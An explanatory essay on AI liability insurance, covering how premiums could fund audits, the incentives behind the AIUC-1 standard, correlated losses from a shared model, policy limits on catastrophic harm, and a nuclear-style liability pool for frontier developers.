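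An audit can lower a premium if it makes claims less likely. Suppose the repair company has a 2 per cent chance each year of a claim that costs an average of £1 million. The insurer expects to pay £20,000 a year and adds half as much again for its costs and profit:

premium = 0.02 × £1,000,000 × 1.5 = £30,000

If a thorough audit leads to repairs that halve the chance of a claim, the premium could fall to £15,000. That saving would cover only a quarter of the £60,000 audit. The insurer would have no reason to offer the same discount for the £15,000 audit unless that audit also prevented claims. A lower premium can therefore help a small company pay for a good audit, but the audit also has to win customers to be worth the price.

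These sums depend on the insurer knowing the chance of a claim. The UK government's toolkit warns that AI is too new for much historical data to exist. Insurers may therefore rely on certificates before anybody knows whether certified companies have fewer accidents. They could find out by recording each customer's audit results and comparing them with later claims. Insurers are well placed to do this because they see claims that companies would not publish. The comparison would provide better evidence than exists for most audit methods, although it would not be a randomised trial.

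As an insurer, the AI Underwriting Company has a reason to keep its AIUC-1 standard strict, but only if it pays the claims itself. If it passes most of the losses to other insurers and keeps the income from new customers, it has more reason to be lenient. A buyer who relies on the standard should therefore ask who would pay if a certified AI agent caused a serious loss.

Insurers could also face many claims at once. If a thousand insured companies build their products on the same model, one flaw in it could affect all of them on the same day. Auditing each company separately would not reveal how large the total loss could be. The insurer should therefore want an audit of the model's developer too, and if it covers enough customers, it may have the bargaining power to get one.

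Insurance is least useful for the worst disasters because every policy has a limit. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, and its policy pays at most $50 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $500,000. It has a strong interest in preventing ordinary claims but very little reason to care whether a disaster costs $50 million or $10 billion. An audit designed for this insurer would concentrate on mistaken refunds and leaked data, even if the developer's models could help someone make a biological weapon.

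Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, wants regulation and stronger legal liability for developers. Liability would give developers more reason to pay for rigorous audits, but a company cannot pay more in damages than it has. American law addresses a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring operators of large reactors to carry private insurance and to share the cost of a big accident at any one plant, up to a cap. If frontier developers had to join such a pool, each would lose money when a competitor's lenient auditor missed a problem that led to a big accident.
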